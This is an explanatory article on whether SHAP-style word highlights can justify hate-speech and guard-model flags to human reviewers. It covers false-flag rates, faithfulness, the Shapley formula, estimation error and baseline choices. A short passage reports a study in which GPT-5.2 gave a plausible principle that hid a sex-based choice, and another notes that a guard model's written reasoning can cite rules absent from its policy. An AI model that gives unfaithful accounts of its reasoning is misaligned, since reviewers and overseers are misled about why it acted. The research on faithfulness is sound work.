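# Can feature attributions justify a safety classifier's flags to human reviewers?

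## Flags, highlighted words and what would count as a justification

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that scores how likely a text is to break a content or safety policy, such as a rule against hate speech. Social media platforms, newspapers with comment sections and AI companies use these classifiers. If the score passes a threshold, the text gets a flag and may go to a human reviewer, who decides whether it breaks the policy and upholds or overturns the flag.

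The reviewer may see some of the text's words in colour. The colours come from a feature attribution, which assigns each word a share of the classifier's score. The best-known attributions belong to the SHAP family, which divides up the score using the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory. Whether the coloured words can serve as grounds for the flag, like the grounds a court gives for a ruling, depends on what "justify" means.

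### From text to reviewer

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services, including OpenAI's and the Perspective API from Google's Jigsaw unit, which handled 500 million requests a day in 2021. All five work in much the same way. A website sends a comment and gets back a list of scores for different kinds of harm. The website sets a threshold and decides what to do with comments that score above it. Some sites have a moderator read the comment with the score as a guide. Others send moderators only the comments that score close to the threshold, and sites with few staff may delete whatever scores above it. Jigsaw advises against full automation because the models make mistakes.

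AI companies review chatbot conversations in a similar way. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists flag accounts and conversations, and trained staff then review the flagged exchange alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time.

The human review that follows a flag can have serious consequences. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of the person who later carried out the attack at Tumbler Ridge, in Canada. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government in a letter that the case went to human review and that OpenAI banned the account. But the company saw no credible and imminent planning, and did not alert the police. O'Leary added that it would do so under its revised criteria. The flag was correct, and the hard part was for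 people to decide how to interpret it.

Flags are more often wrong than right, at least where the harm is rare. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, and estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful. The best classifiers placed about half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of scores. So for every 100,000 tweets, a team reviewing that top 3.2% would read 3,200 and find roughly 145 hateful ones, which means more than 95% of the flags would be wrong. A higher threshold makes a larger share of flags correct but misses more hate, and Tonneau and colleagues found no threshold that avoided both problems. How highlights affect reviewers' judgement of wrong flags therefore matters at least as much as how they affect judgement of right ones.

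### Scores, labels and written reasons

Many safety classifiers are fine-tuned models. Developers start with a general language model, often a small one such as Google's BERT, and train it further on thousands of texts that people have labelled as safe or unsafe. The resulting model gives any text a score. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier "never actually sees the safety policy". It learns whatever separates the unsafe examples from the safe ones, which may not be what the policy's writers had in mind.

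A guard model checks the inputs or outputs of an AI system. It is usually a language model itself, and it usually outputs a label. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes Meta's Llama Guard 3 as writing "safe" or "unsafe" and, for unsafe content, naming the categories that the content violates. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy from the developer along with the text, and it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. When *CourtGuard* (2026) used it for comparison, the model gave its verdict as a 0 or a 1 with codes for the hazard categories, in a separate channel from the reasoning.

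Written reasons look much more like a justification than coloured words do. However, OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard warns that the reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that does not reflect the policy the developer supplied. A reviewer could therefore read a fluent explanation based on a rule that is not in the policy.

Guard models that reason have not replaced small fine-tuned ones. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, and in areas such as biology and self-harm it runs small, fast classifiers first and has a reasoning model examine only what they flag. The two designs have also become less distinct. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard model built on a compact encoder, broadly the same design as BERT. With 0.3 billion parameters,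 the model was competitive with guard models of 7 to 27 billion on nine safety benchmarks, at up to sixteen times the throughput.

The difference in output matters because an attribution divides a number among the words of the input. A fine-tuned classifier outputs such a number. With a guard model, an analyst can use the probability that the model assigns to the word "unsafe", but if the model writes out its reasoning first, that probability depends on the reasoning as well as the user's text.

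### Faithful and plausible

Suppose a comment scores 0.80 and a blank text scores 0.10. SHAP divides the difference of 0.70 among the words, giving perhaps 0.55 to "idiots", 0.20 to "you", minus 0.05 to "please" and nothing to the rest. Each word's share is its Shapley value, which is the average change in the score when that word is added, taken over all the orders in which the words could be added. Hartmann and colleagues display these values in the usual colours, with red for words that raise the hate speech score and blue for words that lower it.

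Such a display can be judged on both its faithfulness and its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Researchers had often conflated the two, which Jacovi and Goldberg considered dangerous. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may leave the judge worse off than any other kind. A reviewer assessing a flagged text is in a similar position.

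A recent case shows how hard such an explanation is to spot. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave language models a driving dilemma in which going straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, and its written explanation cited a sensible-sounding principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Its first choice therefore did not come from a principle against taking action, but nobody could have discovered this from the first answer alone.

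Mayne and colleagues found the inconsistency because they test faithfulness by whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs. Most models' explanations of themselves helped on average, but 5% to 15% of the explanations misled all five observer models. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation simpler than the model loses something, so the practical question is whether it is faithful enough for its purpose.

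### Three meanings of "justify"

Someone who claims that an attribution justifies a flag could mean that it correctly identifies the features that moved the score, that those features are a good reason for the flag under the policy, or that seeing the attribution helps reviewers uphold correct flags and overturn wrong ones. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

A true account of why a classifier flagged a post may not be a good reason for the flag. This is clearest when the classifier reacts to the name of a group. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, trained BERT on posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech. The model then classified this line from the *New York Times* as hate speech: "for many Africans, the most threatening kind of ethnic hatred is black against black".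 To see which words the model relied on, Kennedy and colleagues masked each word in turn, used a language model to vary the words around it, and averaged the change in the score. The twenty words that most affected the score in the Gab test posts included slurs, as one would hope, but also "jews", "islam", "muslim" and "mexican".

Some independent evidence supports that account of the model. On 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained group names and, presumably, no hate speech, the model wrongly flagged about 22%. When Kennedy and colleagues deleted the group names from the training and test texts, wrong flags fell to about 10%, though the model also became worse at finding real hate on Gab. A training penalty on the importance of group names reduced wrong flags as much, with less loss of detection. So the names were causing many of the wrong flags, but the presence of the word "muslim"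 doesn't justify a flag under any sane hate speech policy.

Commercial products have had the same fault for years. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) compared an early version of Perspective's toxicity model with a later one, and found that the early version gave high scores to harmless sentences containing "gay" or "homosexual". The later version still did this, but less. In the 2025 audit by Hartmann and colleagues, SHAP still ranked "gay" and "muslim" among the words that contributed most to wrong flags by OpenAI's service. The audit's coders used the SHAP colours to decide why each text was misclassified, so their explanations depend on the attributions being faithful. In a separate experiment that does not depend on this, the researchers replaced the name of a minority with that of a majority group, kept the rest of the sentence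 the same and compared the scores. "Gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Two reviewers could reach opposite decisions from the same accurate attribution. If "gay" is highlighted in red in an otherwise neutral sentence, one reviewer might see that the classifier has reacted to the word alone and overturn the flag. A hurried reviewer might take the red as a sign that the word is offensive here and uphold the flag.

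Highlights can also help users without accurately describing the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the model when the system highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight would misrepresent the model.

A highlighted word may also fail to justify a flag because hate speech policies depend on whom a text attacks and whether the writer means it. In the tweets that Tonneau and colleagues studied, the main source of wrong flags was profane or aggressive language that did not target a protected group. Other wrong flags came from tweets that quoted hate speech to discuss it. An attribution could correctly put all the weight on a swear word or a quoted slur in such a tweet, but the reviewer would still have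 to work out from the whole sentence whether the policy applies.

### Wrong flags, misses and overreliance

A false positive is a flag on a text that does not break the policy. The examples in *SLAyiNG* (2025), a collection of queer slang, are all harmless, yet at a threshold of 0.5 one hate speech classifier flagged 7.81% of them and another flagged 31.16%. A false negative is a text that breaks the policy but gets no flag. The two errors trade off against each other. On ToxiGen, a set of mostly machine-written statements that contains much veiled hate, Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones.

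Highlighting words in flagged texts can't reduce those misses, because a reviewer who works through the flags never sees them. But the reviewer can add new misses by overturning correct flags, and can let false positives stand by upholding wrong ones. Upholding a wrong flag because the classifier raised it is an example of overreliance, which means following the classifier when it is wrong.

Overall accuracy can hide overreliance. In an invented example, 60 of 100 flags are right. Without highlights, the reviewer upholds 45 of the right flags and overturns 25 of the 40 wrong ones. With highlights, the reviewer is more inclined to agree with the classifier, and so upholds 57 of the right flags but overturns only 15 of the wrong ones. Correct decisions rise slightly, from 70 to 72, but the number of harmless posts removed rises from 15 to 25. The highlights would look like a success if an experiment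 reported only the total, so results for right and wrong flags need to be reported separately.

Only experiments with people can settle whether highlights help. These experiments need texts whose correct label the researchers know and a comparison group that sees the same flags without highlights. The evidence for faithfulness has to be about the model. It includes mathematical results on what an attribution can guarantee, tests that erase the highlighted words and check whether the score falls, and attacks that change the explanation but not the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgment should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, because anyone able to judge whether an explanation matches the model would not have needed the explanation. Whether a stated reason is a good one depends on the policy and, where the law requires platforms to give reasons, on the law. Swapping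 group names in a text can expose a bad reason, but someone still has to say what the policy forbids.

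## How a Shapley attribution is computed for a text

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 as a way to divide money in games where players gain by cooperating. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) illustrates it with a market for gloves, where a pair is worth a dollar and a single glove is worth nothing. Suppose one player has a left glove and two others have a right glove each. They enter a room in random order, and each gets credit for whatever their arrival adds to the value of the gloves in the room. A player's Shapley value is their average credit over the six possible orders. The owner of the left glove completes a pair unless they arrive first, so their value is 67 cents. Each owner of a right glove completes a pair in only one order, so their value is 17 cents.

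*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which treats the features of an input as the players and the model's output as the money. For a safety classifier, the players are the words of a post. But the classifier scores whole texts, so the analyst also needs a value function, a rule for scoring the text when only some of the words are present. A common rule replaces each absent word with a baseline, such as a mask token, and scores the result. The choice of baseline can change the attribution a good deal.

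### The formula and a worked example

The Shapley value of word *i* is a weighted average:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}p(S)\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],\qquad p(S)=\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}$$

Here *n* is the number of words in the text. The sum runs over every group *S* of words that leaves out word *i*, including the empty group, and |*S*| is the number of words in *S*. The value function *v* gives the score when only the words in a group are present, so the square bracket is the change in the score when *i* is added to *S*.

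The weight *p*(*S*) is the share of all orders in which exactly the words of *S* come before *i*. There are |*S*|! ways to arrange the words before *i*, (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! ways to arrange the words after it, and *n*! orders in total. The formula therefore averages the contribution of *i* over all orders of arrival, as in the glove market.

Take the text "I hate women" with some invented scores. With no words present the score is 0.02. "Hate" alone scores 0.30, "women" alone scores 0.20, and the two together score 0.92. "I" never changes anything. Three words can arrive in six orders:

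| Order of arrival | "I" adds | "hate" adds | "women" adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, hate, women | 0 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| hate, I, women | 0 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| hate, women, I | 0 | 0.28 | 0.62 |
| I, women, hate | 0 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| women, I, hate | 0 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| women, hate, I | 0 | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| **Average** | **0** | **0.50** | **0.40** |

The attributions add up to 0.90, the rise in the classifier's score from 0.02 to 0.92. Alone, "hate" adds 0.28 and "women" adds 0.18. The remaining 0.44, almost half of the rise, appears only when both words are there, and the Shapley value splits it equally between them. A reviewer who sees 0.40 on "women" can't tell from the number that most of it depends on "hate" also being in the text.

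A word's Shapley value also differs from its removal effect, which is how much the score changes when only that word is deleted. Deleting "hate" from the full sentence would lower the score by 0.72, from 0.92 to 0.20, but its Shapley value is 0.50.

### The cost of an exact answer

Each word can be present or absent, so a text of *n* words has 2<sup>*n*</sup> versions, and the formula uses the score of each version. A three-word text requires eight scores, and a 50-word post requires about 1.1 quadrillion.

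*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) lists times per input of 8.28 milliseconds for the paper's own 86-million-parameter classifier and 58.88 milliseconds for the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3, both on an Nvidia H100. At those speeds, with inputs processed one at a time, an exact attribution for the 50-word post would take about 295,000 years with the small classifier and 2.1 million years with Llama Guard 3. Some kinds of model, such as linear models and decision trees, have exact shortcuts, but for a neural network that reads text the analyst has to approximate.

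The table applies the same timings to the approximations described below. Processing many inputs at once would shorten all of these times.

| Method, for a post of 50 words | Model calls | Small classifier | Llama Guard 3 (1B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 1.1 quadrillion | 295,000 years | 2.1 million years |
| 25 sampled orders | about 1,230 | 10 seconds | 72 seconds |
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 200 | 2 seconds | 12 seconds |
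| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 2,000 | 17 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Partition SHAP, full balanced tree | about 1,840 | 15 seconds | 108 seconds |

### Sampling orders

The simplest approximation is to average over a random sample of orders. For each one, the analyst starts with no words, adds them one by one and records each change in the score. For a 50-word text, this takes 49 new calls per order, plus two calls shared by all orders, one for the empty text and one for the full text.

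The estimate is right on average, but any single run can be off. If the only order drawn for "I hate women" is the written order, "hate" gets 0.28 and "women" gets 0.62, which reverses their correct ranking. With 25 random orders, "women" still ranks above "hate" about 11% of the time. The variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders, as *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) notes, so halving the typical error takes four times as many orders.

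The estimates add up to 0.90 in all of these runs, including the wrong ones, because adding the words in any order starts with the empty text and ends with the full one. A display may therefore rank the words incorrectly even when its numbers add up.

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) describes antithetic sampling, a way to get a more accurate estimate from the same number of calls. It pairs each random draw with its opposite, so each random order is also run backwards. For "I hate women", one such pair gives the exact answer, because "hate" comes before "women" in one order and after it in the other. The estimate still has some error for longer texts, where three or more words can interact.

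### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee's own general-purpose method, KernelSHAP, turns the problem into a regression. It draws random groups of words and gets the score of each group from the model. It then looks for one number per word such that, for any group, the starting score plus the numbers of the words present comes as close as possible to the model's score. Lundberg and Lee showed that if a group *S* has the weight

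$$w(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

then the best-fitting numbers are the Shapley values, provided the regression covers every group. The binomial coefficient in the denominator counts the groups of that size. The original proof was incomplete, and van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, sets out a full one.

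The weight is infinite for the empty text and the full text, so the fit must match their scores exactly. Among the rest, the weight is highest for groups with very few words or nearly all of them. In a 50-word post, about 23% of the random draws contain a single word or all the words but one.

The regression for "I hate women" is easy to do by hand if we leave out "I". The attributions for "hate" and "women" must add up to 0.90. Attributions of 0.28 and 0.18 would match the single-word scores exactly, but they add up to only 0.46. Both single-word groups have the same weight, so the least-squares solution splits the missing 0.44 evenly between the two words, giving 0.50 and 0.40, the same values as before.

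With KernelSHAP, each call to the model gives information about every word, so it often needs fewer calls than sampling orders does. But it isn't always the better choice. When Chen and colleagues compared estimators on three tabular datasets, KernelSHAP with antithetic sampling was the most accurate for 10 and for 79 features. With 280 features, the best methods took more samples for the features whose effects varied most. They suspect this helps when many features hardly matter, which is probably the case in a long post.

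### What sampling error does to the ranking

A reviewer is likely to notice the few most strongly coloured words and ignore the numbers, so the ranking matters more than the exact values. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) tested how stable the ranking is. They used BERT models fine-tuned on Yelp restaurant reviews and on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. For each of 500 examples per dataset, they ran the same attribution five times with different random seeds.

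KernelSHAP gave poor results. With 200 samples per review, two runs agreed on average on only 1.1 of their top five words. With 2,000 samples they agreed on 2.5, and with 8,000 on 3.7. Agreement was somewhat higher on the sentence pairs, at 1.8, 3.2 and 4.1. Sampling 25 orders gave agreement of 3.4 on the reviews and 3.5 on the sentence pairs, but it took longer than KernelSHAP with 8,000 samples because each order needs about one call per token. Yang and colleagues also found that rankings were less stable for longer texts, with a marked decline already at 20 tokens.

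These were not safety classifiers, and the right number of samples for a toxicity model could differ. But with a limit of 200 calls, two reviewers could easily open the same flagged post and see mostly different words in red, even though the classifier and the score are identical. Fixing the random seed would make the two displays match but would not make either more accurate. It would be better to run the attribution several times and colour only the words that consistently rank highest.

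The average error does not reliably show whether feature rankings are stable across runs. With 25 samples, KernelSHAP's mean squared error on the reviews rounded to zero, but the rankings from different runs were almost uncorrelated.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues trained another BERT model to predict Shapley values directly from the text. The model took less than 50 milliseconds per text, compared with 3.47 seconds for KernelSHAP with 200 samples, and it always gives the same values for the same text. But it learned from estimates based on 25 sampled orders, so it predicts approximate Shapley values.

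### Grouping words in a tree

Partition SHAP, another method in the SHAP family, needs fewer classifier calls because it restricts which words can be present together. It arranges the words in a tree, joining neighbouring words into phrases and phrases into larger parts of the text. It first divides the credit between the two largest parts, then divides each part's credit between its two halves, and continues down to single words. At every split, it scores the words only with the neighbouring parts wholly present or wholly absent.

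The result is an Owen value. Like a Shapley value, it is an average over orders of arrival, but it includes only orders in which the members of each group arrive consecutively. With a balanced tree, the number of calls grows roughly with the square of the number of words, and 50 words need about 1,840 calls. If the budget runs out before the calculation is complete, the credit for an undivided phrase is split equally among its words. A complete calculation has no sampling error for a given tree.

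The tree affects the attributions. Take the text "I hate women and girls" and an imaginary classifier that gives a score of 1 if "hate" appears with at least one of the two targets, and 0 otherwise. This is the same game as the glove market, with "hate" as the left glove. The Shapley values are 0.67 for "hate" and 0.17 each for "women" and "girls". Now suppose the tree puts "hate" and "women" in one half and "girls" in the other. "Girls" can no longer be added between "hate" and "women", so it never completes a pair. The Owen values are 0.75 for "hate", 0.25 for "women" and 0 for "girls", although the classifier treats the two targets exactly alike. A reviewer would see "women" in red and "girls" uncoloured only because of where the tree happened to split the sentence.

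### Scoring a guard model's label

Islam and Surdeanu applied SHAP to a fine-tuned classifier that labels prompts as safe or unsafe. They masked sets of tokens and recorded how the probability of "unsafe" changed. They then added up the token values within each word, because tokens are often fragments of words. Finally, they highlighted the words whose totals were above a cutoff, which they had tuned so that the highlights best matched existing word labels.

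For a guard model, a Shapley attribution divides up the probability of "unsafe". *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes Meta's first model of that name, from which this probability is easy to obtain. The input contains the policy categories and the conversation, and the output begins with a single-token verdict whose probability can serve as the score. To attribute the score, the analyst keeps the instructions and policy fixed, masks only words in the user's message, and records the probability of "unsafe" after each masking.

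Llama Guard's score for an empty text is far from zero. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports that the model assigned a prompt of a single space a 75.5% probability of being safe, which leaves about 24.5% for "unsafe". The attributions add up to the difference between the full text's score and this starting score, so the first 24.5 points are not attributed to any word.

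The starting score can be much higher when the guard model is judging a chatbot's reply. With the reply replaced by a space, the average probability of "safe" was 62.1% after safe prompts but only 29.0% after unsafe ones. If the analyst masks only words in the reply, most of the "unsafe" score after an unsafe prompt may already be present when the whole reply is masked. The colours would then explain only the small remainder, and the user's message, which caused most of the score, would have no colours.

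The analyst must also choose whether to measure effects using probabilities or logits. A logit is the raw number that the model computes for a token before converting it into a probability. The difference between the logits of "unsafe" and "safe" gives the log-odds, which are often more informative when the model is very confident. Suppose that removing a slur lowers the probability of "unsafe" from 0.999 to 0.99. The slur's effect is only 0.009 on the probability scale, but it is 2.3 on the log-odds scale, about as large as a change from 0.50 to 0.91. Both numbers describe the model correctly, but they can lead to different attributions, so a display should show which scale it uses.

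The score to be divided among the words depends on the classifier's design. LLaDA-Guard, the guard model in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), uses the difference between how likely the text is under the label "safe" and how likely it is under the label "unsafe". An analyst could divide that difference among the words too, although masking a word would also change the text whose likelihood the model measures.

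### Integrated Gradients

The main alternative to SHAP for neural networks is Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Instead of adding whole words one at a time, it fades in the entire text at once. A language model represents each token as an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline, for instance with all these numbers at zero, and moves in a straight line to the actual values. Along the way it measures the gradient, which is how fast the score changes as each number changes. The attribution for number *i* is

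$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where *F* is the model's score, *x* is the actual input, *x*′ is the baseline, and *α* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Adding up the attributions for all the numbers in a token's embedding gives the attribution for the token. As with the Shapley value, the total equals the difference between the score of the input and the score of the baseline.

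Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient calculations were enough for integrated gradients. The Shapley approach needs one model call per feature for every sampled order. Integrated gradients uses no random sampling, so repeated runs give the same result. But it requires access to the model's internals, so a website that gets only scores from a commercial moderation service can't use it.

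Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can disagree even on a simple function. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, give the example of min(*x*₁, *x*₂), with a baseline of 0 for both numbers and an input of *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 3. On the straight line from the baseline to the input, *x*₁ is always the smaller number, so Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to it. The Shapley value attributes one half to each number. Raising either number alone leaves the minimum at 0, so whichever is raised second gets all the credit, and each is second in one of the two possible orders. Sundararajan and colleagues conceded that preferring one result to the other seems "somewhat subjective".

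## What the Shapley axioms guarantee and what they leave open

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can divide the same score differently, so an analyst needs a reason to choose one over the other. The usual argument for the Shapley value is a theorem Shapley proved in 1953, which shows that it is the only method that meets four conditions, called axioms, for a fair division of credit. Each axiom sounds like something a reviewer would want from coloured words. The theorem takes the value function as given, but with a text classifier the analyst has to choose it.

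### The four axioms

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, states the axioms roughly as follows. *N* is the set of all words in the text, and *S* is any group of words that excludes the ones in question.

| Axiom | Formal statement | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | $\sum_{i\in N}\phi_i(v)=v(N)-v(\emptyset)$ | The attributions add up to the full text's score minus the starting score |
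| Symmetry | If $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S\cup\{j\})$ for every $S$, then $\phi_i(v)=\phi_j(v)$ | Two words that always have the same effect get the same attribution |
| Dummy | If $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S)$ for every $S$, then $\phi_i(v)=0$ | A word that never changes the score gets zero |
| Linearity | $\phi_i(av+bw)=a\,\phi_i(v)+b\,\phi_i(w)$ | The attribution for a weighted sum of two scores is the same weighted sum of their attributions |

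Efficiency means that the colours account for the whole rise in the score. Symmetry gives equal credit to words that contribute equally. In "I hate women and girls", it requires equal credit for "women" and "girls", which the tree-based Owen values failed to give. Under the dummy axiom, "muslim" stays uncoloured if the classifier ignores it. When a platform averages two classifiers, linearity lets the reviewer average their attributions too.

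A short proof, illustrated here with "I hate women", shows that only one method satisfies all four axioms. In the worked example, 0.28 of the rise in the score comes with "hate", 0.18 with "women", and 0.44 only with both. Every value function can be broken up in exactly one way into pieces like these, each of which counts in full when all its words are present and not at all otherwise. By the dummy axiom, words outside a piece get no share of it, and by symmetry and efficiency, the words inside split it equally. By linearity, each word's attribution is the sum of its shares, so "hate" must get 0.28 + 0.22 = 0.50 and "women" must get 0.18 + 0.22 = 0.40.

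Lundberg and Lee based SHAP on a shorter list. They claimed that only the Shapley value has these three properties: the attributions add up, absent features get nothing, and a feature's attribution never falls when its effect on the score grows or stays the same in every group. Van Batenburg points out that they gave no proof. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) found a counterexample, a method that always adds the words in one fixed order and credits each with the change it makes. It has all three properties but violates symmetry, so the list must also include symmetry.

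### The analyst chooses the value function

In the glove market, prices determine the value of each group of gloves, but nothing comparable determines the value of the word "hate" on its own in a classifier. The theorem applies to every value function the analyst might pick, so it doesn't help choose between them.

Sundararajan and Najmi compare three choices for handling absent features. The conditional version averages the model's output over examples in the data that match the input on the present features. The single-baseline version, which they call Baseline Shapley, replaces every absent feature with its value in one fixed baseline. Replacing absent words with a mask token is an example of this. The random-baseline version repeats the Baseline Shapley calculation with many baselines drawn from the data and averages the results.

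The conditional version can give credit to a feature that the model never uses. Sundararajan and Najmi show this with a model that receives two numbers, *x* and *y*, and outputs *y*². In almost all the data, *x* is 1 and *y* is 1 or 2, so the average output is about 2.5. In one very rare case, both numbers are 5 and the output is 25. To explain that case, the analyst must divide the extra 22.5 between *x* and *y*. Learning that either number is 5 is enough to identify the case, so whichever number comes first gets all the credit. Averaging over the two orders gives *x* and *y* 11.25 each.

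Text often contains rare items, so this could easily happen to a flagged post. Suppose a classifier reacts only to a slur, and the post also contains a hashtag that appears nowhere else in the data. Because the hashtag identifies the post, the conditional version would give it about half the credit.

Sundararajan and Najmi saw the same effect on real data. They trained a linear model of diabetes progression that used three of ten patient measurements, but the conditional version also credited the other seven. When they added a tiny amount of noise so that no two patients shared an exact value, all ten measurements got identical attributions.

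Strictly speaking, this doesn't violate the dummy axiom. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) explain in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that the axiom holds for the value function, because the unused feature affects that function's output. The axiom fails for the model, which is what a reviewer cares about.

Sundararajan and Najmi proved a theorem about the model itself. Under some technical conditions, Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies linearity, dummy, symmetry and two further axioms. The first further axiom is that units of measurement must not matter, so a temperature gets the same attribution in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. The second is that if the model's output never falls as a feature increases, the feature's attribution must not fall either. If the second is replaced with an axiom about proportional shares, Integrated Gradients becomes the only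 method that satisfies all five. The choice between the two methods therefore depends on which of these two axioms one accepts, and reasonable people could differ on that.

Both extra axioms are about numerical features, and words don't come in larger and smaller amounts. Chen and Guo (2026) adapt the idea to text in *Shapley in Context*. They prove that if a word never lowers the score relative to its baseline, whatever the other words are, Baseline Shapley never gives it a negative attribution. Their example uses FinBERT, a model that rates the tone of financial text from −1 to 1. A sentence reporting strong earnings for the quarter scored 0.94, and a neutral baseline sentence scored −0.04. Baseline Shapley split the difference of 0.98 by giving "strong" 0.95, "earnings" 0.05 and "for this quarter" −0.02, which is how a financial analyst would read the sentence.

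That guarantee is weaker for moderation. The word "hate" raises the score of many texts but could lower it in "I hate racists", and the condition would then fail. Chen and Guo also wrote their baseline sentence by hand, which nobody could do for every flagged post.

Even under the new theorem, the analyst is free to choose the baseline. If the analyst compares "I hate women" with "I hate" followed by a mask, "hate" is in both texts and gets 0, while "women" gets the entire rise of 0.62. Sarpong and Commey consider this dependence on the baseline correct, because changing the baseline changes the question. In their view, it becomes a fault when researchers leave the baseline unstated or present one result as the only right answer.

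### True to the model or true to the data

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version, but their KernelSHAP software uses the interventional version, which fills in absent features without regard to the ones that are present. The two versions agree when features are independent, but words in a text are not, and researchers have long disputed which version is right.

Janzing and colleagues make the best case for the interventional version. Suppose a model has two inputs and outputs the first, and the two inputs are always equal in the data, either both 0 or both 1. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above average. The conditional version assigns 0.25 to each input, although changing the second would not affect the output. The interventional version assigns 0.5 to the first and 0 to the second. They argue that attributions should explain the computer program, whose inputs cause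 its output, and that how those inputs are related in the outside world is a separate matter. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's shortcut was better than their definition, and attempts to improve SHAP with more accurate conditional estimates are a mistake.

There is also a strong case for the conditional version. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* that the interventional version splices together inputs that never occur, where a neural network's output may be meaningless. They tested this on artificial data with 20 features, where outliers broke the usual pattern in their first five features. A correct explanation would therefore give those five the largest attributions. The detector they trained classified every point correctly, but the interventional explanations were wrong for a quarter of outliers when the data had very little noise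 and for two thirds at the highest noise level. The conditional explanations had a far lower error rate.

Frye and colleagues also showed that the interventional version can miss discrimination. They trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it to stop depending directly on sex. The new model made the same predictions as the original in 98.5% of cases, presumably because other features reveal a person's sex. Its interventional attribution for sex was zero, while the conditional attributions were much the same for both models. A comparable safety classifier would no longer react to "muslim" but would react to "mosque" and "hijab" instead. An interventional attribution would correctly show that the word "muslim" has no effect, but an auditor who looked only at that word would wrongly conclude that the bias was gone.

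Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose. To explain a loan denial to the applicant, they favour attributions that are true to the model. They trained a model on loans from LendingClub, an online lender, and moved each applicant's features to the average one at a time, from highest attribution to lowest. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. But this test favours the interventional version by design, because in a linear model like theirs, a feature's interventional attribution equals the change that results from setting that feature to its average.

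Their second case is a search for genes that affect how a cancer responds to a drug. The scientist wants to understand the biology, and the model is only a tool. The researchers simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional ranking found more of the 40 than the interventional one. The interventional version worked about as well when they used a model that spread credit across correlated genes. That model took seconds to train, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

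A reviewer who asks why the classifier flagged a post is asking about the model, so the interventional version is the better default. An auditor looking for hidden bias has reason to use the conditional version as well. The conditional version takes more work because the analyst must first model how the features depend on each other, as *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) notes. For text, a language model has to fill in the missing words, and its learned patterns then affect the attributions. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice a "catch-22" because the conditional version needs an extra model and the interventional version relies on unrealistic inputs.

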